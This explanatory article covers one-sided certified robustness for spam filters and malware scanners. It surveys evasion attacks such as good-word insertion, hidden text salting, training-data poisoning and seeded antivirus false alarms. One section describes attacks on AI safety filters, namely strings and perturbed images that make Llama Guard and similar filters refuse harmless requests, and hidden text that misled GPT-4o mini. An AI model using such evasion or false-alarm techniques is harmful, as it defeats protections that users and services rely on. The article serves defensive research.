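# Certifying a detector against evasion in one direction: one-sided adversarial robustness, with examples from spam and malware detection

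## What a one-sided robustness certificate promises

One-sided robustness certification, used for detectors that face an opponent, such as spam filters and malware scanners, proves mathematically that no change from a stated set can make the detector let through a harmful input it would otherwise catch. The proof covers only harmful inputs. For harmless ones, the builder asks only for ordinary accuracy, on the assumption that spammers want their own mail delivered and gain nothing when someone else's legitimate mail is marked as spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formal problem for general changes to the input.

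### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector of this kind is a binary classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of two classes. Class 1, the sensitive class, is the harmful one, and class 2 is the benign one. A feature extractor first turns the message or file into a list of numbers $x$. A scoring function $g$ then turns that list into a single number, higher for inputs that look more harmful, and the detector $f_\tau$ compares the score with a threshold:

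$$f_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) + \tau > 0 \\ 2 & \text{if } g(x) + \tau \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The detector flags any input whose score is above $-\tau$, so raising $\tau$ from 0 to 3 lowers the threshold from 0 to $-3$. A harmful input that the detector passes as benign is a false negative, or miss, and a benign input that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm. Raising $\tau$ can only reduce misses and can only add false alarms.

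Evasion means altering a harmful input, after the detector has been trained, until the detector classifies it as harmless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early work on such attacks to 1988 and dates the first demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently discovered that standard optimization methods could find effective alterations against neural networks as well as simpler models.

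### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Training a detector to withstand known attacks, then counting how many still get through, has worked badly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers evaded all ten detection methods examined in one early study, seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and all thirteen in a later batch published between 2018 and 2020. They designed each attack for the particular defence.

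Those counts concern old models, but the gap in the reasoning remains. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, observe that red-teaming, where testers try to break a system, shows "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". They trained three toxicity filters of the kind used with language models, drew boxes around the filters' internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts, and computed the lowest score inside each box. Every configuration of boxes contained points that the filter would pass as benign, although the filters did well on ordinary test metrics. Nobody can turn such a point back into a text, so the result shows that the proof fails for these boxes but does not provide a working attack.

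Those filters lacked a certificate, which is a proof that, for a given input, no change from the stated set alters the detector's decision, no matter who makes the change or how. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being hard to fool and being certifiable are separate properties. A network may resist every attack in practice even though there is no way to prove that it will. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

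### Measuring the size of a change

A proof requires an exact definition of "the stated set", which is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of the starting input. The distance depends on the choice of norm. Suppose the feature extractor maps a spam message to $(0.2, 0.5, 0.9)$ and the spammer's edits change these features to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The change is $\delta = (0.3, 0, -0.4)$. Its $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, $0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7$. Its $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change, $0.4$. The first two are cases of the formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and the third is its limit as $p$ goes to infinity.

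Which changes a ball contains depends heavily on the norm. Here are three changes set against a radius of 0.65:

| Change | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Balls of radius 0.65 that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.6, 0, 0)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | all three |
| $(0.3, 0, -0.4)$ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
| $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$ | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.4 | $\ell_\infty$ only |

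*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates that for inputs of two numbers, the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls are a diamond, a circle and a square. At equal radius, the diamond fits inside the circle and the circle inside the square. A certified radius of 0.65 is therefore a much stronger guarantee in $\ell_\infty$ than in $\ell_1$, and the radius means little without the norm.

### The symmetric definition and the one-sided one

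Most work on certification is symmetric: it seeks a guarantee for inputs of every class. A classifier $f$ has certified radius $r(x)$ at an input $x$ if

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < r(x),$$

and the aim is a large $r(x)$ whichever class $x$ falls into. With two classes and one score, this splits into two separate demands. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) spells them out for a toxicity detector with its boundary at zero. A toxic example counts as certified when even the lowest score that a permitted change can reach is positive. A safe example counts as certified when even the highest reachable score is negative.

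One-sided certification keeps the demand about toxic examples and drops the demand about safe ones. In the definition of Pfrommer and colleagues, $f_\tau$ is certifiably robust at a class 1 input $x$ with radius $r(x)$ if

$$f_\tau(x + \delta) = f_\tau(x) = 1 \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < r(x).$$

The certificate places no requirement on inputs in class 2. The set of allowed changes need not be a ball. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2023) states the same goal for any convex set $X$ of possible inputs, which is to find the minimum of $g$ over $X$ and check that it does not drop below the alarm level. Its example is a classifier for images from a car's camera, where the main concern is an attack that makes the classifier miss a visible pedestrian. The guarantee does not cover attacks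 that make it report a pedestrian who isn't there.

The definition depends on how the detector classifies $x$, not on what $x$ really is. So a newsletter that the filter wrongly flags can also receive a certificate, in which case the false alarm is provably stable. Brau and colleagues point out that certification in general shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an input someone has already tampered with can have a certificate, so a certificate is no evidence that the input is clean.

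A one-sided certificate provides no guarantee for a verdict of "benign" (class 2), so a spam message that has already evaded the filter has no certificate. The relevant certificate is for the spammer's original message, which the filter usually never sees. Robustness is therefore best measured by certified accuracy on a test set of harmful inputs, which is the share of those inputs that the detector catches and would still catch after any change smaller than $r$.

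### What dropping the benign half makes possible

Anyone can score a symmetric method on class 1 alone, as Pfrommer and colleagues did with the existing methods they compared with their own, but rescoring doesn't improve the method. The benefit comes from the freedom to design a different model. Certifying a harmful input requires only a lower bound on the model's score at nearby inputs, while certifying a benign one requires an upper bound, and some designs make the lower bound very easy to compute but the upper bound infeasible.

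The simplest case is a monotone detector, whose harm score never falls when a feature value rises. If the features count things present in a file, adding content never lowers them, so a flagged file stays flagged however much an attacker adds. Benign files can't have the same guarantee. If features from different files can be combined, additions alone can raise every feature of a benign file to at least its value in some flagged file, and the result is then flagged too. In that case, no benign file can have a certificate against unlimited additions unless the detector never flags anything. Malware researchers were using monotone models against added content before the general one-sided definition appeared. Work on guarantees built into the architecture continues, for example in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025).

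Pfrommer and colleagues base their design on convex scoring functions, which are asymmetric in another way. Every tangent plane to a convex function lies below it, so a single tangent gives a lower bound on the score everywhere but no upper bound. Pfrommer (2023) states in a plain-language account, *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, that the architecture produces certificates only for the positive-score class.

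The choice of sensitive class also matters. *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (Anderson, 2024) shows this with points in a plane, where one group surrounds the other. With a purely convex score, the benign region has to be a convex set, which works when the outer group is the harmful one. If the outer group is benign, no convex set can contain it while excluding the inner points, so the model needs an extra transformation of its inputs to separate the two groups.

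### The detector that always raises the alarm

Taken alone, the one-sided demand is empty. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input. A flagged input then stays flagged as long as $L\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $g(x) + \tau$, which gives a certified radius of

$$r(x) = \frac{g(x) + \tau}{L}.$$

If $L = 1$, a spam message with $g(x) = 2$ has a certified radius of 2 at $\tau = 0$, 5 at $\tau = 3$, and 1002 at $\tau = 1000$. The scoring function is the same throughout, but at $\tau = 1000$ every benign message scoring above $-1000$ also goes to the junk folder. Pfrommer and colleagues note that as $\tau$ grows without limit, the detector approaches one that flags everything, with infinite certified radii for class 1 and zero accuracy on class 2.

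Symmetric certification also has a degenerate case. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input and so certifies all of them. The problem shows up in the usual measure, certified accuracy over both classes. On a test set that is half spam and half legitimate mail, a filter that flags every message has a certified accuracy of 50 per cent at any radius. Its certified accuracy on the spam alone is 100 per cent, so a one-sided figure is uninformative unless it is reported with the clean accuracy on benign inputs at the same $\tau$. Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods at the value of $\tau$ where the clean accuracies of the two classes are equal, and for their own model they also plot the whole trade-off as $\tau$ varies.

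### Where certificates come from

The constant $L$ in the example is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change, and it yields certificates for real networks as well as toy ones. The known bound for an ordinarily trained network is far too loose to be useful, so builders constrain each layer to keep it from amplifying changes. According to Brau and colleagues, computing a certificate then takes one pass of the input through the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of parameters.

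Randomized smoothing adds random noise to each of many copies of the input, classifies them, and takes the majority vote. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the vote cannot shift much between them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reviews how this overlap bounds the vote from below and above without any knowledge of the underlying model. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the model per image, by the estimate in *LipNeXt*.

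Bound propagation starts from the whole set of permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain every value the network could produce. Only the lower end of the final interval matters for a one-sided certificate. Computing exact bounds is intractable for large networks, so practical tools often compute looser intervals. Li, Xie and Li point out that when such a tool fails to certify an input, an attack may exist or the bound may have been too loose.

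### Other meanings of "asymmetric" and "one-sided"

The literature usually calls one-sided certification "asymmetric", but some papers use that word for something quite different. In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2022) use "asymmetric robustness" for a certified region that extends further from the input in some directions than in others. In their illustration, inputs run from 0 to 1, the class changes at 0.5, and the input is 0.3. A region that must extend equally far both ways runs from 0.1 to 0.5, because the class boundary is only 0.2 from the input. If the two sides can differ, the region runs from 0 to 0.5. The asymmetry is in the region's shape, and the method certifies inputs of every class. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) applies the word to smoothing noise whose strength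 varies across the input's dimensions.

"One-sided" can also refer to the errors of a tampering detector, which sits beside a classifier and refuses inputs that someone seems to have altered. Such a detector can make two errors, refusing a clean input or accepting an attack, and a one-sided guarantee rules out one of them. Some earlier detectors guarantee that whatever they refuse is an attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims for the reverse guarantee, that the detector refuses every input altered within the size limit in a way that changes the classifier's answer, though it also refuses some clean inputs. The classifier may have any number of classes, and none of them has to be harmful.

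## Checking that the attacker gains only from missed detections

One-sided certification gives no guarantee for harmless inputs, which is acceptable only if nobody has both a reason and a way to tamper with them. The usual argument for accepting this depends on incentives, so it can hold for one detector and fail for another that uses the same model.

### The incentive argument

A spammer who sells watches can reword the message freely. The spammer makes sales only if the filter passes it, so the only reason to reword it is to lower its harm score. Other senders, such as someone writing to a colleague, want their messages to arrive and have no reason to make them look like spam. The spammer can't edit those messages and gains no sales when the filter blocks them.

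Pfrommer and colleagues write that tampering only pushes inputs from the harmful class towards the benign one, and "never conversely". They apply the same reasoning to malware, malicious network traffic, fake news, social media bots, hate speech, insurance claims and financial fraud.

The argument assumes that the attacker controls only harmful inputs, gains when the detector misses one, and never gains when the detector flags an input, whether it is the attacker's own or someone else's. It also assumes that people with harmless inputs want them to pass.

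### The game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned these premises into a game with two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary earns a positive amount when a harmful input passes, and zero from harmless inputs, whatever the filter does with them. The rules also forbid Adversary to alter a harmless input. Altering a harmful one costs money or effort. Adversary therefore looks for the cheapest altered version $x'$ of a message $x$ that the filter would pass, and sends it only if

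$$W(x, x') < \Delta U,$$

where $W$ is the total cost of the changes and $\Delta U$ is how much more Adversary earns from a miss than from a flag.

In the experiments, a missed spam message was worth 20 to the spammer and each added word cost 1. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up a score for each word. Suppose a spam message scores 6 points above the threshold and each innocent word takes off half a point. Adding twelve of these words gets the message through, so the spammer spends 12 to gain 20. A message 15 points above the threshold would need 30 words, which cost more than the miss is worth, so the spammer doesn't change it. If the costs are right, a certificate covering every change that costs less than 20 would cover every change worth making.

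Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on mail from a linguistics mailing list, 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. They compared the ordinary filter with one that anticipates the spammer's best move. These are the results when a false alarm costs the filter's owner ten times as much as a miss:

| Filter and spammer's method | Misses (of 481) | False alarms (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
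| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The numbers are for filters from 2004. The anticipating filter can also let through spam that a careless spammer sends undisguised. To judge a message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam that a rational spammer would have turned into that message. If the message looks like spam that its sender could easily have disguised, the sum is zero, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. A certificate doesn't depend on predicting what the spammer will do, and it also covers the unaltered original.

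The payoffs for false alarms matter most here. Dalvi and colleagues set the filter owner's penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for a miss, because they regard one delivered spam as minor and one lost message as a possible disaster. They assume, without deriving it, that the attacker's payoff for the same false alarm is zero. That is reasonable for a spammer who sells watches, but an attacker who wants to hurt the recipient gains far more from a false alarm than from a miss.

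### When honest people adapt too

In that game only the spammer reacts to the filter. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), everyone can react. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and the other player, Contestant, sees it and may change their own features before Jury judges them. The opening example is school admission. The number of books in a home predicts a child's success, so parents who know this can buy books that nobody will read. Acceptance is worth $+1$ and rejection $-1$, a difference of 2, so a rejected Contestant with features $x$, whether a strong or a weak student, moves to an accepted $y$ only if the cost $c(x, y)$ is less than 2. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), papers in this literature typically assume that everyone wants the same label.

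For a detector, the label everyone wants is "benign". Jury handles a harmful input $x$ correctly only if

$$f(y) = 1 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ with } c(x, y) < 2,$$

with class 1 as the harmful class. This is the one-sided certificate again, with a cost in place of a norm. The condition for harmless inputs is much weaker. Jury has to pass either $x$ itself or something that its sender can afford to turn it into.

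That weaker condition has a drawback that the spam game leaves out. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people with a score of 50 or more deserve acceptance. If anyone can profitably add two points, a pass mark of 50 also admits people at 48 and 49. Raising the mark to 52 shuts them out, but people at 50 and 51, who deserve to pass, must now make an effort to raise their scores. A legitimate shop whose newsletter reads a little like spam faces the same burden when the filter's owner lowers the alarm threshold to strengthen the certificates. Clean accuracy on unaltered benign mail measures this burden badly, because it counts the newsletter as a false alarm even if the shop would have reworded it, and it leaves out the effort of rewording.

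Hardt and colleagues reject the older zero-sum treatment of spam for their setting, because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college. They still tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right. The method is efficient when the cost of a change depends on one value for the starting point and another for the end point, as with the price of extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also calls the global optimum intractable.

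Strategic classification supports the one-sided assumption in one respect, because honest senders also alter their inputs to get them classified as benign. But in its game each Contestant can change only their own features, so no rival can edit somebody else's application.

### Attackers who want false alarms

The security literature has long considered rivals who gain from false alarms. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks by the error they cause. Integrity attacks cause misses, which let harmful input in, while availability attacks cause false alarms, which make the defender's own system block legitimate input. In the paper's example, an unscrupulous merchant wants a network filter to stop customers from reaching a competitor's web shop.

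They also distinguish attacks that corrupt the training data from attacks that only send chosen inputs to a trained detector. In 2010 they found few availability attacks of the second kind against learned detectors. They suspected that an attacker who can't influence the training has easier ways to shut down a service.

An attacker who can influence a filter's training can make it misclassify legitimate mail with relatively few messages. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned a spam score for each word from labelled mail. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, the organisation correctly labels it as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. With a training set of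 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That share of about 1 per cent somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were very long. About 200 of them held more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and used an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and could guess only 30 per cent of the words in a target, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets.

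They tried two defences. The first measured how much each new message reduced the filter's accuracy and left the harmful ones out of training. It caught every broad attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it couldn't recognise attacks aimed at a single future message. The second reset the alarm thresholds after each round of training. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure".

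SpamBayes is obsolete, but the experiment contradicts a premise of the incentive argument for reasons that aren't specific to that filter. The attacker wanted the organisation to label the attack messages as spam, because otherwise the filter would have learned nothing from them. An attacker can therefore benefit from having their own input flagged whenever the detector learns from what it flags. Ordinary spammers may also benefit from false positives, because people who keep losing real mail switch the filter off and then receive all the spam.

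A symmetric certificate would not have stopped this attack either, because a certificate against evasion applies only to the model as trained.

### Harmless files that antivirus products flagged

Malware scanners have suffered the same kind of attack outside the laboratory. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Virus Bulletin, 2013), Microsoft's researchers describe how someone fed their automated systems hundreds of crafted clean files containing fragments of known detection patterns. A day later, the company's product was flagging clean files. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours, but by then it had reached hundreds of thousands of customers. In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) put the number of crafted files and suspect reports in the thousands per month.

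Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. In 2015 Reuters quoted anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, who accused it of tricking rivals into flagging good files. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS". Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files among security companies.

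Antivirus products could be led to flag harmless files, whoever exploited this weakness. KrebsOnSecurity recounts an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging all ten. Dr.Web, a competitor, sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all products did. Most of this spread came from companies copying each other's verdicts, and a certificate for a single detector does not address such copying.

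### False alarms in AI safety filters

Recent work on AI safety filters, which screen requests before a chatbot or image service handles them, is more directly relevant to the choice between one-sided and symmetric certification, because an attacker can alter a harmless input without interfering with the filter's training.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) inserted a short, innocuous-looking string into other people's requests. About 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, block more than 97 per cent of safe requests. The attacker needs access to the filter's internal parameters and some way to change the text that the victim's software sends. Someone with that much control over the software could do plenty of other damage, although wrongly blocked requests may be harder to trace than a crash.

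*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the victim. The attacker takes harmless photographs, changes each pixel by at most about 3 or 6 per cent of its range, and posts them publicly. Other people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, which the filter then refuses. Across four filters for images and text, between 70 and 86 per cent of the altered pictures raised an alarm under realistic requests, compared with less than half a per cent of the same pictures unaltered. Compressing the images reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, and smoothing them kept it above 60 per cent.

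Pictures made for one filter raised an alarm in another less than 4 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that this low rate would suit an attacker running a competing service, because its own filter would keep working. The attacker needs the target filter's parameters, which are public for open models. The experiments show that the attack works, but not that anyone has used it against a real service.

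One-sided certification provides no protection in this case. The alterations lie inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball around a benign input, so a symmetric certificate of sufficient radius would guarantee that they can't change the detector's output. The incentive argument fails because the person who submits the picture is not the person who altered it.

### A test for one-sidedness

Before choosing a one-sided certificate, a builder should find out who benefits from each kind of error, who can alter harmless inputs before the detector scores them, and how much harm a false alarm does. The builder should consider these answers together, because an attacker needs access as well as a motive. For example, if a rival wants a message blocked but can't alter it, the message needs no certificate against that rival.

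It is best to check, for each feature, who can change it. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) sorts features by how much it costs an attacker to change them. A fake Twitter account with few followers is cheap and one with many is expensive, so a spammer can't easily fake popularity. The paper considers changes made by the owner of a harmful account. The same exercise works for an enemy who wants a harmless account flagged, but the answers can differ. For example, the account's owner chooses the words of a post, while anyone can file a complaint about it.

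| Detector | Who gains from a false alarm | Who can alter what it reads about harmless inputs | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | a competing bidder, or a spammer who wants the filter switched off | the sender; outsiders only through training data | a lost message that nobody may notice |
| Malware scanner | a rival of the software's maker or of the scanner's | the developer; outsiders through altered copies and shared verdicts | a working program blocked for many customers at once |
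| Payment fraud detector | someone who wants to damage a shop | the payer and the shop; outsiders by sending the shop suspicious payments | a refused sale, or a frozen account |
| Moderation of reported posts | the author's opponents | anyone who can file a report | a lawful post removed, perhaps when it matters most |

For spam, the assumption that the attacker gains only from missed detections fits an attacker who changes the text of a message. The training data needs a separate check, because an outsider can use it to affect how the filter classifies other people's mail.

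Malware detection is similar, but more is at stake in each false alarm. Malware authors supply the files and want them to pass, and legitimate developers want their programs to pass too. Benign files are at risk because antivirus vendors share samples and copy each other's verdicts. Boris Sharov, Dr.Web's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity that a good product is tested against a large collection of known clean files, but conceded that no company can collect them all.

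When a detector scores single transactions, payment fraudsters gain only from missed detections, since nobody wants a shop to refuse their own payment. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later work than Dalvi's almost identically titled paper, gives the example of fraudsters splitting one huge transaction into many small ones to avoid detection. If the detector scores whole shops or accounts, an enemy can also gain from a false alarm by sending suspicious payments to an honest shop. Barreno and colleagues imagined a similar attack on networks, in which an attacker fakes hostile traffic that seems to come from a legitimate computer so that the defender blocks that computer.

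Mass reporting, in which a group coordinates complaints to have a post removed, fails this test because the group gains from a false alarm and also produces the evidence for it. A one-sided certificate can still make sense for the words of the post, which only the post's author controls. Applied to the number of reports, the certificate guards against missed detections when the group wants a false alarm, and a monotone detector makes the campaign easier.

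One-sided certification is also the wrong goal for a filter that screens pictures or documents strangers could have altered, at least when refusals do harm. Symmetric certification fits that case, because the attacker makes small changes to a benign input to get it refused. It would do little against mass reporting, because attackers can file any number of complaints without changing the post. To defend against that, the platform has to decide how much to trust the people who complain.

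## Spam filters, malware scanners and other detectors in use

Detectors often process more than the victim sees or runs. A mail filter may score text that the mail program never displays, and a malware scanner may score parts of a file that never execute. An attacker can change this extra material freely, because the attack depends only on what the victim sees or runs. The kind of extra material varies between types of detector, as does the rate of false alarms that users will tolerate.

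### Spam filters and good words

Classic statistical spam filters, such as naive Bayes, add up weights for the words in a message's subject and body and for details from its headers. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

Take a filter that flags any message scoring above 2, so that $\tau = -2$. A spam message contains "pills", with a weight of 3, and "discount", with a weight of 2. It scores 5, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", with a weight of $-2$, and "regards", with a weight of $-1.5$:

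$$3 + 2 - 2 - 1.5 = 1.5$$

The message now passes with its sales pitch intact. This is a good-word attack, a simple kind of additive attack.

A filter this simple can be certified by hand. Suppose that $-2$ and $-1.5$ are its two most negative weights and that repeating a word has no effect. One added word can lower the score to 3 at worst, so the original message has a certificate against any single added word, but not against two. More generally, a message with score $s$ stays flagged after any $k$ additions if

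$$s + w_1 + \dots + w_k > 2,$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the $k$ most negative weights of words that the message doesn't yet contain.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words an attacker would need to add to get spam past realistic filters. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum-entropy filter chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set each threshold so that the filter flagged 10 per cent of legitimate mail, a high rate that they blamed partly on labelling mistakes. The table shows their estimates of how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

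| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Common English words (best list) | 898 | 845 |
| Words far more common in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Words chosen after about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Words chosen after about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

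Random words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with them and the filters had learned this. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites the experiment as evidence that random or common words don't work against naive Bayes. The attack becomes practical when the spammer chooses words well, and sending test messages helps the spammer choose much better ones. Lowd and Meek note that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million spam emails delivered, but not to reach 1,000 accounts.

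The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to evade with test messages. At the same false-alarm rate, it missed 31 per cent less spam, but it relied on some very large negative weights. Its most helpful word for a spammer supplied 63 per cent of the reduction in spam score that a typical blocked message needed, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a lower false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, both filters became more vulnerable.

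Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. When a simulated spammer could add up to 100 words per message, naive Bayes blocked 63 or 87 per cent less spam, depending on the word list, and maximum entropy blocked over 99 per cent less. After retraining on altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the retest used words from the same lists, so the recovery would last only until the spammer found new ones.

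### Mail filters today

Large providers now use much bigger models than these older filters. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing (messages that impersonate someone to steal passwords or money) and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If both figures hold for spam, fewer than about 10,000 spam emails a minute get through. In late 2024, Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20 per cent more spam than before. Google also relies on users' reports to keep its filters current, which lets it retrain quickly but gives outsiders some influence over the training data.

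A filter's blocking rate for all spam averages over careful and careless senders, so it doesn't measure robustness to disguised messages. Spammers still add good words, and they now commonly hide them from the recipient. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes this practice, known as hidden text salting, in malicious email that Cisco monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. One scam email impersonating PayPal contained a hidden sentence with good news about an order. Another email's visible text was in English, but its hidden French words misled the language detection in Microsoft's mail filter. Because recipients don't see the hidden text, spammers can put anything in it without making the message less convincing.

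Language models can fail in the same way if they receive a message's full source code. Cisco Talos gave a real phishing email to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Adding a little hidden text changed the model's interpretation of the email from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. The demonstration used an old, small model and did not test any mail provider's filter.

One defence is to remove hidden text before scoring a message. If the feature extractor discards exactly what the recipient can't see, hidden additions can't change the features or the verdict. This is difficult because the extractor has to match what every mail program displays. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email, but flagging all hidden content would cause false alarms because legitimate senders also hide tracking images and alternative layouts for different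 screens.

The toy filter's certificate doesn't cover one form of salting, in which attackers insert invisible characters between the letters of a brand name so that a filter looking for the name no longer finds it. This only adds characters to the message, but it removes a feature, because "contains the brand name" changes from 1 to 0.

### What malware scanners read

Many malware scanners are static, which means that they examine a file without running it. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, call them a key first line of defence, because extracting the features is cheap enough to do at scale. What they read depends on the type of file:

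| File | What the scanner reads | What an attacker can easily change | What must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows program | byte statistics, header fields, text strings, imported functions, signature details | unused data, extra strings, names of file sections | the code that does the harm and the functions it calls |
| Android app | requested permissions, calls to the operating system, component names, web addresses | code and permissions copied from harmless apps | the permissions and calls that the harmful code needs |
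| PDF document | keywords, author and date fields, the arrangement of the objects inside | descriptive fields, extra pages, unused objects | the exploit and whatever triggers it when the file opens |

Attackers can also delete or disguise parts of a file, but this is riskier because the malware may not work without the parts they remove. Most research on evading static scanners therefore focuses on additions.

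Herzog and colleagues explain why adding content to a file can evade so many of these scanners. A common design records which of several thousand fixed features a file contains. A linear model then adds up one weight for each feature present, as the toy spam filter does. The first layer of an ordinary neural network does the same with a list of numbers for each feature instead of a single weight. In both cases, features from harmless software can cancel evidence of harm that is still in the file, unless the builder makes the detector monotone.

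The fixed list also causes the detector to miss malware that was not altered to evade it. In the collection of Android apps that Herzog and colleagues used, 85 per cent of the distinct strings from the test period never appeared in the training year. A list of 10,000 strings contained only 27 per cent of the strings in a typical app from the test period.

### Malware that every scanner missed

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent public test of static detection on difficult malware. They collected data on 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows, Android and PDF files, that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a standard model, an ensemble of decision trees, on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. It caught 94.5 per cent of the malware while flagging 1 per cent of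 benign files. That false-alarm rate is too high for many malware detection tasks, which need one below 0.1 per cent.

A separate "challenge" set holds 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected at first. When VirusTotal rescanned the files at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products flagged each one. Joyce and colleagues combined these files with the benign files from the ordinary test set and measured the model's precision-recall score, which reflects both how much malware the model catches and how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect score is 1. The score fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.57 on the combined set.

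Part of that drop comes from the proportions of malicious and benign files. The ordinary test had equal numbers of each, while the challenge test had about 48 benign files for each malicious one, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the malware were no harder to detect. The chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one doesn't depend on these proportions. It also fell, though less sharply, from 99.7 to 95.4 per cent, which means the model ranked such pairs wrongly about fifteen times as often.

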